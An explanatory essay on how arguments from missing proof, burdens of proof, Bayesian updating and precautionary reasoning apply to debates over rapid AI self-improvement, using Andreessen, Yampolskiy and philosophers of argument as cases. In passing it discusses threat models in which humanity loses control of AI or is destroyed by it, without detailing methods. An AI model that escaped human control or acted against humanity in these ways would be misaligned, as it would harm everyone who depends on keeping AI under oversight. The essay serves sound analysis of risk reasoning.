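# The burden of proof in debates about speculative AI risks

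## Two arguments from missing proof

In a debate, the burden of proof is the duty to give reasons or evidence for a claim. If nobody meets that duty, the opposing view stands by default. The idea comes up often in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the feared harms depend on capabilities that AI systems do not yet have, or have only in part. One such capability is rapid self-improvement, a hypothesised process in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up the development of better AI systems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Irving John Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it, and so might far surpass human intelligence fairly quickly. The paper lists this as one step in a longer argument that people could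 permanently lose control of AI.

People who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen and people who fear it both appeal to missing proof. The doubters offer a discounting argument:

1. Nobody has demonstrated rapid self-improvement.
2. Therefore people should discount it.

The worried offer a planning argument:

1. Nobody has shown that rapid self-improvement is impossible.
2. Therefore people should plan for it.

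Each conclusion conflates what to believe about the capability with what to do before anyone knows, but answering one question does not settle the other. Someone who discounts the capability may think that it will never come, or only that nobody should spend money on it yet. Someone who plans for it may expect it, or may think it unlikely but terrible if it comes. Homeowners can likewise buy fire insurance without contradicting their belief that their houses will not burn down.

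### The argument from ignorance

Both arguments are arguments from ignorance, which treat a claim as false because it has not been shown to be true, or as true because it has not been shown to be false. Lander University's *The Appeal to Ignorance*, a page of course notes on scientific reasoning, describes both patterns and classes them as normally fallacious, though sometimes persuasive.

The name comes from the English philosopher John Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* derives the standard textbook list of bad arguments mainly from his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) and a treatise by Aristotle. Locke used *argumentum ad ignorantiam* for a conversational move in which a speaker requires an opponent "to admit what they allege as a proof, or to assign a better", in the passage reproduced in ICAR's *Argument From Ignorance*. He thought the move established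 nothing, because my not knowing a better way does not show that the other man's way is right. A forecaster makes the same move in arguments about AI by telling a doubter to produce a better forecast or accept the one offered. The modern sense of the term covers any inference from a lack of proof, even when no one is pressing an opponent.

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. The discounting argument is invalid because something that has never been demonstrated may still turn out to work, as every successful invention did. The planning argument is also invalid. Nobody has proved that a stranger's bequest won't arrive in tomorrow's post, but that is not a good reason to include one in a household budget.

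A contradiction also shows that the underlying pattern cannot be valid in either direction. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), a conference paper on argumentation theory, opens with a medieval proof: nobody has ever proven that God does not exist, so God exists. Replacing the claim with its denial gives an equally persuasive proof that God does not exist. The same is true of any open question, including whether rapid self-improvement will happen. Nobody has proved that it will or that it won't, so if the pattern were valid, rapid self-improvement both would and would not happen.

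Invalid arguments can still be good ones. Most of what people believe about the future rests on reasoning that later information could overturn, which philosophers call defeasible reasoning. Martin Hinton (2018), in *Informal Logic*, distinguishes the argument from ignorance as a logical fallacy from its use as defeasible reasoning, and thinks the real challenge is to show when people may reasonably use it. Looking at how people in the AI debate appeal to missing proof helps with this, because they seldom do it as bluntly as in the numbered versions above.

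### Andreessen and Yampolskiy

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls the fear that AI will kill humanity "non-scientific". He asks those who hold it what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says these questions go mainly unanswered, apart from the reply "You can't prove it won't happen!" The essay thus contains something close to both arguments, one that he makes himself and one that he attributes to his opponents.

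The three questions are fair. If the people who predict a catastrophe cannot name anything they would expect to see beforehand, others have less reason to share their confidence. That is a reason to withhold belief in the catastrophe, but not to believe the opposite, because "AI will never do this" is also a forecast with no obvious test.

Besides pointing to missing proof, Andreessen argues that AI is mathematics and code, that evolution has not primed it to fight for survival, and that it therefore has no goals and will not acquire any. This argument depends on whether a system needs to be alive to pursue a goal. It does not address rapid self-improvement, since AI systems could speed up AI research without having goals. Andreessen also accepts speculation more readily when it concerns benefits. He writes that if AI replaced all human labour, productivity would grow far faster than ever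 recorded and the prices of existing goods would fall to almost nothing, though nobody has demonstrated this either.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, by contrast, places the burden of proof on developers. His *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) surveys the objections to worrying about AI and answers them one by one. It argues that, as with "any other product or service", developers must show that their AI will be safe whatever its capability, wherever people use it and for however long. This is a claim about who must act, and on what evidence. A developer's failure to prove that a system is safe does not show that the system is dangerous.

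Requiring developers to prove safety has a different difficulty as a rule for action, which Yampolskiy himself points out. He compares the task to proving that a particular pit bull is safe to everyone, which people have long known to be impractical, and he expects it to be harder still for more capable agents. He thinks the most we can hope to show is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". If that is right, no developer could ever meet the burden, and the rule would decide every case against the developer before anyone had looked at the system. Some people would welcome that result, but they would then need to defend the rule as a ban, based on its harms and benefits, and appealing to the burden of proof would add little to their case.

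Elsewhere in the survey Yampolskiy comes closer to the plain planning argument. To those who think superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is centuries away, he replies in part that they ignore "a non-zero possibility" of its coming sooner. To those who give it a very small probability, he replies that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against their view. But one chance in ten and one chance in a trillion both give infinity when multiplied this way, so evidence about the probability no longer matters as long as it is above zero. The same arithmetic also supports the other side. Yampolskiy calls safe superintelligence a possible solution to all the other threats to humanity's existence, and even a tiny chance of that would justify building it as fast as possible.

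Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) apply the planning argument to self-improvement in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title. They quote a sceptic who observed that the AI systems of the time were fairly simple mathematical objects, that most ways of improving them seemed to consist of adding data, and that this did not seem likely to lead to recursive self-improvement. They answer that "new possibilities could immediately create a self-improving system". That is possible, but the sceptic had given a reason based on how developers were then making progress, even if that reason could go out of date. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy name no method and give no probability, and they could have given the same answer whatever the sceptic had observed. Their argument is stronger when they add that a self-improving system might arrive before anyone had a solution in place. This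 point is about the consequences of preparing too late, and it requires only that the probability be large enough to justify preparing.

### Possible, probable and harmful

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one: that rapid self-improvement is possible, that it will probably happen by some stated date, and that it will do serious harm if it happens. Yampolskiy lists a separate objection to each. The objections are that self-improvement is impossible, that superintelligence is too far off to matter, and that it would probably not be catastrophic.

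Different evidence bears on each claim. A single working system would prove that rapid self-improvement is possible, but would not show whether the outcome was harmful. An impossibility proof, meaning an argument from stated assumptions that something cannot be done, would rule out all three claims if its assumptions held. The absence of such a proof leaves open the possibility of rapid self-improvement, but does not show that it will happen or that it would be harmful.

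The probability of harm from rapid self-improvement by a given date is the product of the probabilities that the process is possible, that it happens by then if it is possible, and that it does harm if it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana and Ben both think there is a 90% chance that the process is possible. Ana thinks that, if it is possible, it has a 50% chance of happening by the date and a 2% chance of doing harm if it happens, while Ben puts these chances at 2% and 50%. Both get a 0.9% probability of harm, so they might think they agree. But if the process begins, Ana's probability of harm rises to 2% and Ben's to 50%.

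There is some evidence about where people in these debates disagree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a set of language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On the risk to humanity's existence, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, left out pairs from the same speaker, and judged that 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The two sides disagreed mainly over forecasts and causal claims, and rarely over current facts.

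One pair that Koçak and colleagues examine closely is Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures, that is, about probability and harm. One podcast is a narrow sample, and guests who never met may talk past each other in ways that a conversation would fix. Still, if the finding holds more widely, proof that a capability is possible would settle less of the dispute than its participants tend to assume.

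In the same study, speakers across all topics stated about 95% of their forecasts openly but left roughly a third of their causal claims unsaid, which suggests that arguments go unexamined at the causal steps. A listener who hears a date for rapid self-improvement may have to ask what would make it lead to disaster, or what would prevent that.

### Updating odds on missing evidence

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) proposed using probability theory to measure how good an argument from ignorance is. They argue that some of these arguments are legitimate when read as claims about probability, and that the textbook examples are merely weak.

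The method needs two quantities. The prior probability is how probable a claim is before a given piece of evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is then:

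new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a hiker wakes in a hut after a snowy night and wonders whether a bear has crossed the clearing since the snow stopped. From what she knows of the valley, she puts the chance at 20%. She walks the whole clearing and finds no tracks. If a bear had crossed, she thinks there is a 10% chance that wind would have covered its tracks. If no bear had crossed, there would certainly be no bear tracks. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 divided by 1, or 0.1. Multiplying her prior odds of 0.25 by 0.1 gives new odds of 0.025, a probability of about 2.4%.

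Counting mornings gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 mornings like this one, a bear crosses on 200 and leaves no visible tracks on 20 of those. On the other 800, there are no bears or tracks. So she would find no tracks in the clearing on 820 mornings, and a bear would have crossed on 20 of them, or 2.4%.

Now suppose that she only glances through a frosted window at dawn and sees no tracks. She would have missed them 95% of the time if a bear had crossed, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 and the probability falls only from 20% to about 19%. Seeing no tracks is strong evidence against a bear after a careful search, but almost none after a glance. The prior also matters. If the hut stood beside a den and she had started at 90%, the careful search would have lowered the probability only to about 47%.

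Both arguments about rapid self-improvement fit this form. If the process will never happen, nobody could have demonstrated it by now, so the lack of a demonstration can only lower the probability that it will happen or leave it unchanged. If the process is possible, no sound proof of its impossibility can exist, so the lack of such a proof can only raise the probability that it is possible or leave it unchanged. Any evidence from either absence therefore favors the side that cites it, and its strength depends on how likely a demonstration, or a proof, would have been to appear by now if there were one to find.

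The hiker should base her belief about the bear on the new odds, but her choice of precautions also depends on how much she would have to give up for each one. At 2.4%, she may well spend ten minutes hanging her food from a branch and still go on the trip.

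## What a burden of proof is and who carries it

A burden of proof specifies who must produce evidence and how strong that evidence must be. Lawyers call the required strength the standard of proof. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, list the standards that courts use. From weakest to strongest, they are a scintilla of evidence, a preponderance of the evidence (more convincing than the other side's), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. People who argue about AI tend to dispute who carries the burden and leave the standard unspecified. For example, a sceptic may say that the burden is on those who worry about rapid self-improvement, without saying whether they must show that it is certain, more likely than not, or just likely enough to plan for.

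### The positive claim

A popular rule puts the burden on whoever makes the positive claim. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) quotes an eighteenth-century version from the philosopher George Berkeley, in which one speaker insists that the proof "should lie on him who has the affirmative".

Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, reject the rule that the burden falls on whoever makes the positive claim, for two reasons. One is that anybody can restate a positive claim as a negative one, or vice versa. For example, "some AI system will improve itself rapidly" means the same as "it is false that no AI system will improve itself rapidly", and the sceptic's "no AI system will improve itself rapidly" means the same as "every AI system will fail to improve itself rapidly". If the burden depended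 on wording, either side could get rid of it by rephrasing its claim.

Their other reason is that the rule can give the wrong answer even when it is clear which claim is positive. Historians say that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in concentration camps, and Holocaust deniers dispute this. The historians make the positive claim, but they produced their evidence long ago, so the burden now lies with the deniers.

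The rule has some justification, and rewording does not remove it. One example can prove that a thing exists, while proving that it exists nowhere may take an endless search. Pigliucci and Boudry point out that to show that no alien spacecraft ever visits, someone would have to watch the whole surface of the Earth all the time. Asking the believer for evidence first therefore often saves effort. But this is only a guide to where to look for evidence, not to what to think while none has turned up. It also helps less with a future capability, since the believer cannot yet produce an example even if the claim is right.

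### The less probable claim

Pigliucci and Boudry place what they call the evidential burden on whichever claim is less probable given what people already know. To stop each side from choosing a convenient prior, they want everyone to start from shared background knowledge, which in practice means what the relevant experts agree on. Astronomers think it quite plausible that life has evolved elsewhere, but extremely unlikely that aliens have crossed the distance to Earth. Someone who says that a strange light was an alien spaceship therefore carries the burden, even if he has collected many sightings.

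On this view, the burden of proof can shift as knowledge grows. Pigliucci and Boudry think that climate scientists once had to prove that people were warming the planet, that they have since done so, and that the burden now falls on those who deny it.

Experts are harder to identify for a capability that does not exist yet. Pigliucci and Boudry expect ufologists to claim expertise on UFOs, and answer that the relevant experts are those whose fields have already convinced the rest of science. This test rules out astrologers, but it does not settle the argument over rapid self-improvement, because computer scientists disagree about it, and people who build current systems well may not be good at forecasting later ones.

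I would press a different objection harder if the prior were known: the burden then adds nothing to it.

 

The hiker in the snow initially put the chance that a bear had crossed at 20%. Since that made a crossing less likely than not, the evidential burden fell on the claim that one had happened, but she would still have been wrong to treat the chance as zero. Talk of burdens encourages this kind of rounding because it lets the opposing view stand by default. Pigliucci and Boudry themselves warn against a prior of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

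### Burdens within a single debate

John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence, imagined an owner who wants an investor to put money into his property, and an opponent of the deal. If the investor stays in doubt, he keeps his money and the owner loses. Walton and Macagno use the example to explain the difference between global and local burdens of proof, a distinction they trace to Walton (1988). The owner has the global burden, which lasts for the whole argument. Local burdens apply only to particular steps. In their continuation of the story, the owner cites a town planner who expects prices to rise, the opponent replies that the planner is the owner's brother-in-law, and the owner answers that many other experts agree. The opponent never has to prove that the investment will lose money, but he has to back up his charge of bias if someone challenges it.

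Sceptics about rapid self-improvement often move between two positions that carry different global burdens. Someone who says "you haven't shown that it is coming" need only cast doubt, but someone who says "it isn't coming" has a thesis of his own and owes reasons for it, just as his opponent does. Both sides also take on local burdens. A sceptic who argues that a demonstration would have appeared by now should explain why he expects one so soon, and a forecaster who replies that a company would keep such a result secret should explain why it wouldn't leak.

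Outside a courtroom, however, people seldom agree in advance on what the issue is or what standard applies. Walton and Macagno concede this, but reply that nobody can judge whether a remark is relevant without assuming what the issue is. Their reply is a good reason to ask what a debate is about, but it does not show that one party must start with the heavier burden.

### Courts, ladders and ulcers

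Dare and Kingsbury think that unequal burdens are rare outside a few special settings, and that people mistakenly treat those settings as models for all reasoning. One such setting is formal debate, where an argument stands until the other team rebuts it and the adjudicator cannot penalise a mistake that the opponents fail to point out. These rules make sense because a debate is a contest of skill, but they would be absurd in a search for the truth.

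Courts care more about truth than debaters do, but they also protect rights. A New Zealand judge dismissed a marijuana possession charge against Chris Fowlie because the police search that found the drug in his pocket had been unreasonable. Dare and Kingsbury read the presumption of innocence in the same way, as requiring courts to treat the accused as innocent without taking a position on whether he is.

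Their third setting is safety. A handyman comes to clean Tim's gutters and finds his own ladder too short, so Tim offers him another. The handyman may fairly ask Tim to show that it is safe. Dare and Kingsbury think this is because a fall is so much worse than a blocked gutter ("better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls"), though many people would say it is because Tim made the claim.

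Dare and Kingsbury argue that when truth is the aim, both sides owe reasons, and giving one side an initial advantage makes mistakes more likely. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence in 1983 that linked ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. In one study, every participant with a duodenal ulcer carried it. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Marshall's report for its annual meeting, one of eight rejections among 67 submissions. A double-blind trial in 1988 confirmed the role of the bacterium, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury blame the delay on doctors who treated the acid theory as the default and demanded too much evidence for the bacterial one.

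Supporters of a new theory usually do have more work to do than supporters of an old one. Dare and Kingsbury argue that the burden is still equal, because supporters of the old theory have already done their share and can point to the results. They also admit that the ulcer case was partly about safety. The existing drugs healed about 95% of patients within several weeks and had few side effects, while the proposed antibiotics had known ones. A doctor at the time could therefore have thought the bacterial theory was probably true and still prescribed the old drugs.

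Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, offer the best reply to Dare and Kingsbury. They distinguish having evidence from having to produce it. They agree that inquiry treats both sides alike in the evidence they need to have, since whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers that of its denial by the same amount. But time is limited, so it can be efficient to make one side present its evidence first, even when everyone wants only the truth. An astronomer can use the fact that the Earth is a slightly flattened sphere without proving it again, while someone who announces cold fusion should explain why it is worth investigating.

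By this reasoning, if a forecaster announces that rapid self-improvement will begin next year, his listeners can fairly ask for his reasons first. If he has none, they may turn to something else, but his lack of reasons doesn't show that he is wrong.

Dare and Kingsbury allow exceptions, one of which is relevant to AI. Tax authorities make taxpayers prove their income because taxpayers hold the records. A company that tests its AI systems in private also knows things that outsiders do not, so asking it for evidence is a good way to get at the truth, whatever the stakes. In another of their exceptions, the used-car sale, the seller knows most about the car but has a motive to keep quiet. An AI company may have the same motive, in which case its answers are most useful when somebody else can check them.

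### Verdicts and degrees of belief

Hahn and Oaksford, the psychologists who proposed using probabilities to measure arguments from ignorance, doubt that ordinary discussions need a burden of proof. Courts need a rule for cases in which the evidence runs out because a trial has to end in a verdict, but people in a discussion can just become more or less confident. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of rapid AI self-improvement from 5% to 8% has learned something, even though neither side has won. Walton and Macagno report that Hahn and Oaksford consider the spread of the legal idea into everyday argument a "hasty transference". Aijaz and colleagues quote Hahn and Oaksford as seeing little point in assigning a burden unless there is "a threshold degree of conviction above which an action should be adopted".

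Walton and Macagno object that everyday arguments often lead to decisions too. Wigmore's investor, for example, must either invest or keep his money. They are right that he needs a threshold for investing, but he can still hold whatever degree of belief the evidence supports about whether the property will make a profit. The same distinction between belief and decision applies to debates about AI. Readers can adjust their beliefs gradually, while a government has to either pass a law or not, and doing nothing for another year is also a decision.

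### When a precaution is worth its cost

Pigliucci and Boudry call a burden prudential when people assign it because one kind of mistake would do more harm than the other. Smoke alarms are made sensitive enough to give false alarms because missing a fire is worse. Criminal courts risk acquitting guilty people because convicting an innocent person is worse. People can disagree about which mistake is worse. Senator Joseph McCarthy accused one person of communist sympathies on the grounds that nothing in the files disproved them. Most people would put the burden on the accuser, given the harm that a false accusation does, but Pigliucci and Boudry note that McCarthy may have given more weight to the threat of communism.

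They also write that consequences can favour one of two equally probable claims. Consequences can be a reason to act on one of the claims, but not to believe it, just as a ladder's height makes a fall worse without making the rungs weaker.

A little arithmetic keeps the two apart. Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss L and has probability p if nobody does anything. A precaution costs C and would remove a fraction r of the loss. On average it saves p × r × L, so it is worth taking when

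p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × L)

If C = 1, L = 1,000 and r = 0.5, the precaution is worth taking when p exceeds 1/500, or 0.2%. Counting cases gives the same threshold. At a 0.2% risk, 1,000 cases would produce two disasters and a total loss of 2,000. The precaution would prevent half of that loss, or 1,000, and taking it every time would also cost 1,000.

If the possible loss were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to 0.02%. If the precaution cost ten times as much, it would rise to 2%. Neither change is a reason to revise the probability p, which should change only in response to evidence about the world.

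Ana and Ben disagreed about why rapid self-improvement was dangerous, but both put the probability of harm at 0.9%. If this precaution would work equally well on either account, both should pay for it, because it would cost 1 and save them 4.5 on average. Someone who put the probability at 0.1% should refuse, because it would save only 0.5. If all three argued about who had the burden of proof, they would be arguing about whether the probability was above or below 0.2%, the break-even point.

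The same method can turn a legal maxim cited by Dare and Kingsbury, that it is better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail, into a standard of proof. If one wrongful conviction is exactly as bad as a hundred wrongful acquittals, a court should convict only when guilt is more than a hundred times as probable as innocence, that is, when the probability of guilt is above 100/101, or about 99%.

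One limit of the formula is that it weighs losses by their average, which most people do not do. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) observes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. People who feel this way about disasters will accept a somewhat lower threshold. The fraction r is a bigger problem for rapid self-improvement, because nobody can say with much confidence how far a given precaution would reduce the harm from a process nobody has seen. If r is close to zero, even a probable disaster does not justify the expense.

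Different responses also require different amounts of evidence. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticizes one of the main arguments for expecting AI to threaten humanity's existence. It cites an international summit, more than $600 million in funding and a California bill, and says that so much concern calls for "a correspondingly strong argument". Given these different thresholds, that demand is fair if "correspondingly" means in proportion to how demanding the response is, so that a summit needs a weaker argument than a ban does.

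Those who want precautions also have a step in their argument to justify. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) condenses an essay by Alex Flint into four premises: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have been dangerous in the past, uncoordinated deployment for profit adds to the risk, and "prudence demands precaution". The first three premises concern how likely and how large the harm would be. The fourth also depends on whether the precaution would work and what drawbacks it would have.

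### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a well-known version of the prudential burden, called the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, takes the weak form. It says that governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, takes the strong form and says that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof".

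Sunstein accepts the weak form. He calls it a truism but thinks it is useful, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one poll opposed costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. He agrees that unlikely disasters can matter, and says a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention.

Sunstein criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, which he reads as a demand to regulate anything that might hurt people or damage the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He says that it "leads in no direction at all", because precautions carry risks too. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A ban on genetically modified crops may prevent ecological harm but may also deprive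 poor countries of cheaper and healthier food. If a possible risk is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids both the activity and the ban. Sunstein argues that people don't notice this because they look at only some of the risks, often the unfamiliar ones.

C in the formula therefore has to include any harm the precaution might do. Suppose the precaution costing 1 also brings a 0.1% chance of some other loss of 1,000. That adds 1 to its expected cost and raises the threshold from 0.2% to 0.4%. Slowing down AI research could have such side effects, such as delaying useful medicines. Counting them may make a precaution look worse, but people can still decide whether to take it, because its expected cost will rarely equal the expected loss it prevents.

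The law professor Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a default that the proponent can overturn. The United States already reviews new drugs this way, barring a company from selling one until it has shown that the drug meets the legal standard. Lawmakers could let the proponent win by showing that the benefits exceed the costs. The default could also be a warning or a partial restriction instead of a ban.

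Sachs adds that weighing every trade-off in advance can also cause paralysis. US law required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk, and to compare the costs and benefits of possible restrictions, before it could act. He reports that as of 2011 the agency had not managed to get asbestos, a known carcinogen, off the market. Sunstein, by contrast, uses asbestos to show that substitutes carry risks too.

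Sachs is more convincing than Sunstein on whether the strong form can work, since drug regulators do reach decisions. But who carries the burden matters much less than what the proponent must show, and lawmakers have to choose that standard by weighing the same costs and risks that Sunstein wants them to weigh. Sachs also does not think the principle should govern every risk.

### Pascal's mugging

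If larger stakes lower the threshold, large enough stakes lower it almost to zero. With C = 1 and r = 0.5, a possible loss of a trillion would justify the precaution at a probability of just over two in a trillion. Anyone who could describe a big enough disaster could then dictate what everyone else should do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made this into a puzzle in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim hands over five dollars. The victim thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But the mugger can name an enormous number with only a few symbols, so he can raise the stakes much faster than his story loses credibility. In one mathematical notation, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes.

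In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a philosophical dialogue, the mugger offers a reward instead. He promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for Pascal's wallet. If the chance that he delivers is one in ten quadrillion, the promise is worth 100 happy days on average. That is more than Pascal would lose with the wallet, so he hands it over. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that tiny chances of extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines and examines this view.

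One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends a version of this but acknowledges that the choice of cut-off remains a little arbitrary. Another reply is to cap how much any outcome can count, however vast. Both have drawbacks, because Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpleasant features. Some theories require people to give up any sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormous. Some let people pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The rest allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

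A more modest reply is that the mugger has given no evidence. His victim can just as easily imagine that paying him will bring about an equally vast disaster. If nothing makes one story more probable than the other, they cancel out, and the victim has no reason to pay.

This reply does not work when there is evidence for one side. People also already take precautions against small risks. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that if we dismiss work on humanity's long-term future because its chances of success are small, most of our reasons would also count against wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. He also thinks it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

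Whether a warning about AI amounts to a mugging therefore depends on where its probability comes from. Someone with reasons for putting the chance of harm at 0.9% is far from making the mugger's argument. The bare planning argument is close to it, because "nobody has shown that it is impossible" establishes at most that the probability is above zero. To justify spending money, its defenders must either show that the probability exceeds the threshold or make the stakes so large that any probability above zero will do. The mugger does the second, which is most tempting when the loss includes every generation that might ever live. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue, the mugger begins by asking how long the Earth can sustain human life.

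### What Andreessen and Yampolskiy disagree about

Andreessen's complaint that fears of AI are non-scientific is about what to believe. Koçak and colleagues break his argument into premises, including his explicit demand that extraordinary claims have extraordinary proof. They add a premise he leaves unstated, that the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim. He is assigning an evidential burden, and his case for it depends on that unstated premise. He concludes that the fears are unfounded speculation. To conclude that we should take no precautions, he would also need to show that the probability of AI destroying humanity is below the threshold for each available precaution.

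Yampolskiy's demand that developers prove their systems safe imposes a prudential burden, one about what to do, like Tim's duty to vouch for the ladder. Yampolskiy also answers people who think superintelligence very unlikely by multiplying their small probability by an infinite value. This answers a claim about how likely superintelligence is (p) with a claim about how much is at stake (L). They could accept his multiplication and still be right that superintelligence is very unlikely.

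A reader could partly agree with both men. Suppose Andreessen's questions persuade her to cut her estimate of the probability of disaster from 5% to 0.5%. She should still take the precaution that costs 1, because its threshold is 0.2%, but she should now refuse one that costs 5 and works no better, because its threshold is 1%. Yampolskiy's demand is one of the high-cost precautions, since he doubts that any developer could ever meet it, so the case for it depends heavily on the probability that Andreessen disputes.

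## When missing evidence counts against a future capability

The hiker's careful search of the clearing is a counterexample to the popular slogan "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." The astronomer Carl Sagan used the slogan about intelligent life on other planets, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If the slogan were true as a general rule, we could learn nothing from the lack of a demonstration of rapid self-improvement.

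Even the geologist credited with the slogan did not treat it as a general rule. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to an argument in the 1890s about boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Most geologists thought that glaciers had carried them there. Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors, and asked where the glacier had left its terminal moraine, the bank of debris that builds up at a glacier's front. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that there was already a candidate for the moraine, and that a missing moraine would not rule out an ice sheet. He quoted the slogan and attributed it to Dugald Bell. Yet in 1897 Bell argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it would have left traces all over the country and hardly any had turned up. Such widespread traces are less likely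 to disappear than a single moraine, so their absence is stronger evidence.

### When a failed search counts

In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) shows that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false whenever three conditions hold, which he calls uncertainty, genuine evidence and total evidence.

Uncertainty means that nobody is already sure the claim is true. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 100% will never lower that probability, whatever evidence she finds or fails to find.

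Something is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to be found when the claim is true than when it is false. If tracks in the snow are more likely when a bear has crossed a clearing, then untouched snow is more likely when no bear has. So if finding tracks would raise the probability that a bear crossed, finding none must lower it. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle", since any experiment that could support a hypothesis could also count against it.

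The same condition explains why somebody has to look for evidence before its absence counts. If the hiker stays in bed with the shutters closed, she will see no tracks whether or not a bear has crossed, so seeing none gives her no reason to think that no bear has. Stephens makes the same point about medicines. If nobody has checked whether a drug has harmful side effects, the lack of evidence for them is no reason at all to think it has none.

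Total evidence means taking into account everything else people know. Stephens imagines sharing a cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. Tracks are normally a sign of a bear, but this friend would leave the snow smooth whether or not a bear had passed. If the hiker had such a friend, her probability would stay at 20% however carefully she searched. Similarly, if a company keeps its research results private, outsiders who look for signs of rapid self-improvement and find none may have no reason to think it less likely.

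Stephens's argument establishes which way the probability moves, but not how far. He suspects that the slogan is popular partly because of statistics, where researchers have good reason to worry about weak tests. A small drug trial may show no clear difference between the drug and a placebo because the drug does nothing, or because the trial had too few patients to reveal a modest benefit. This is a null result, meaning that researchers tested for an effect or ability and did not find it. A null result from a weak test, like the hiker's glance through the frosted window, is only weak evidence of absence.

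### What should have appeared by now

Stephens also discusses a version of the reasoning that does without probabilities, which he takes from Walton (1996):

1. If the claim were true, I would have evidence for it.
2. I have no evidence for it.
3. Therefore the claim is false.

Unlike the discounting argument, this one is deductively valid, so any dispute has to be about its premises. In "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes concludes that the culprit was not a stranger, because the dog would have barked at a stranger and it did not bark. If the dog had been deaf, its silence would not have supported that conclusion.

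Missing evidence counts against a future capability only if we would expect to see signs of it already. A capability that will arrive in ten years can leave only signs of its early stages today. Similarly, an empty building site is strong evidence that no tower will open there next month, but weak evidence that none will open there in ten years. For example, a sceptic who cites the lack of a demonstration as evidence that rapid self-improvement won't begin within ten years must assume that, if it were going to, we would already see signs of it. The sceptic should be able to say what those signs are and why they would have appeared by now.

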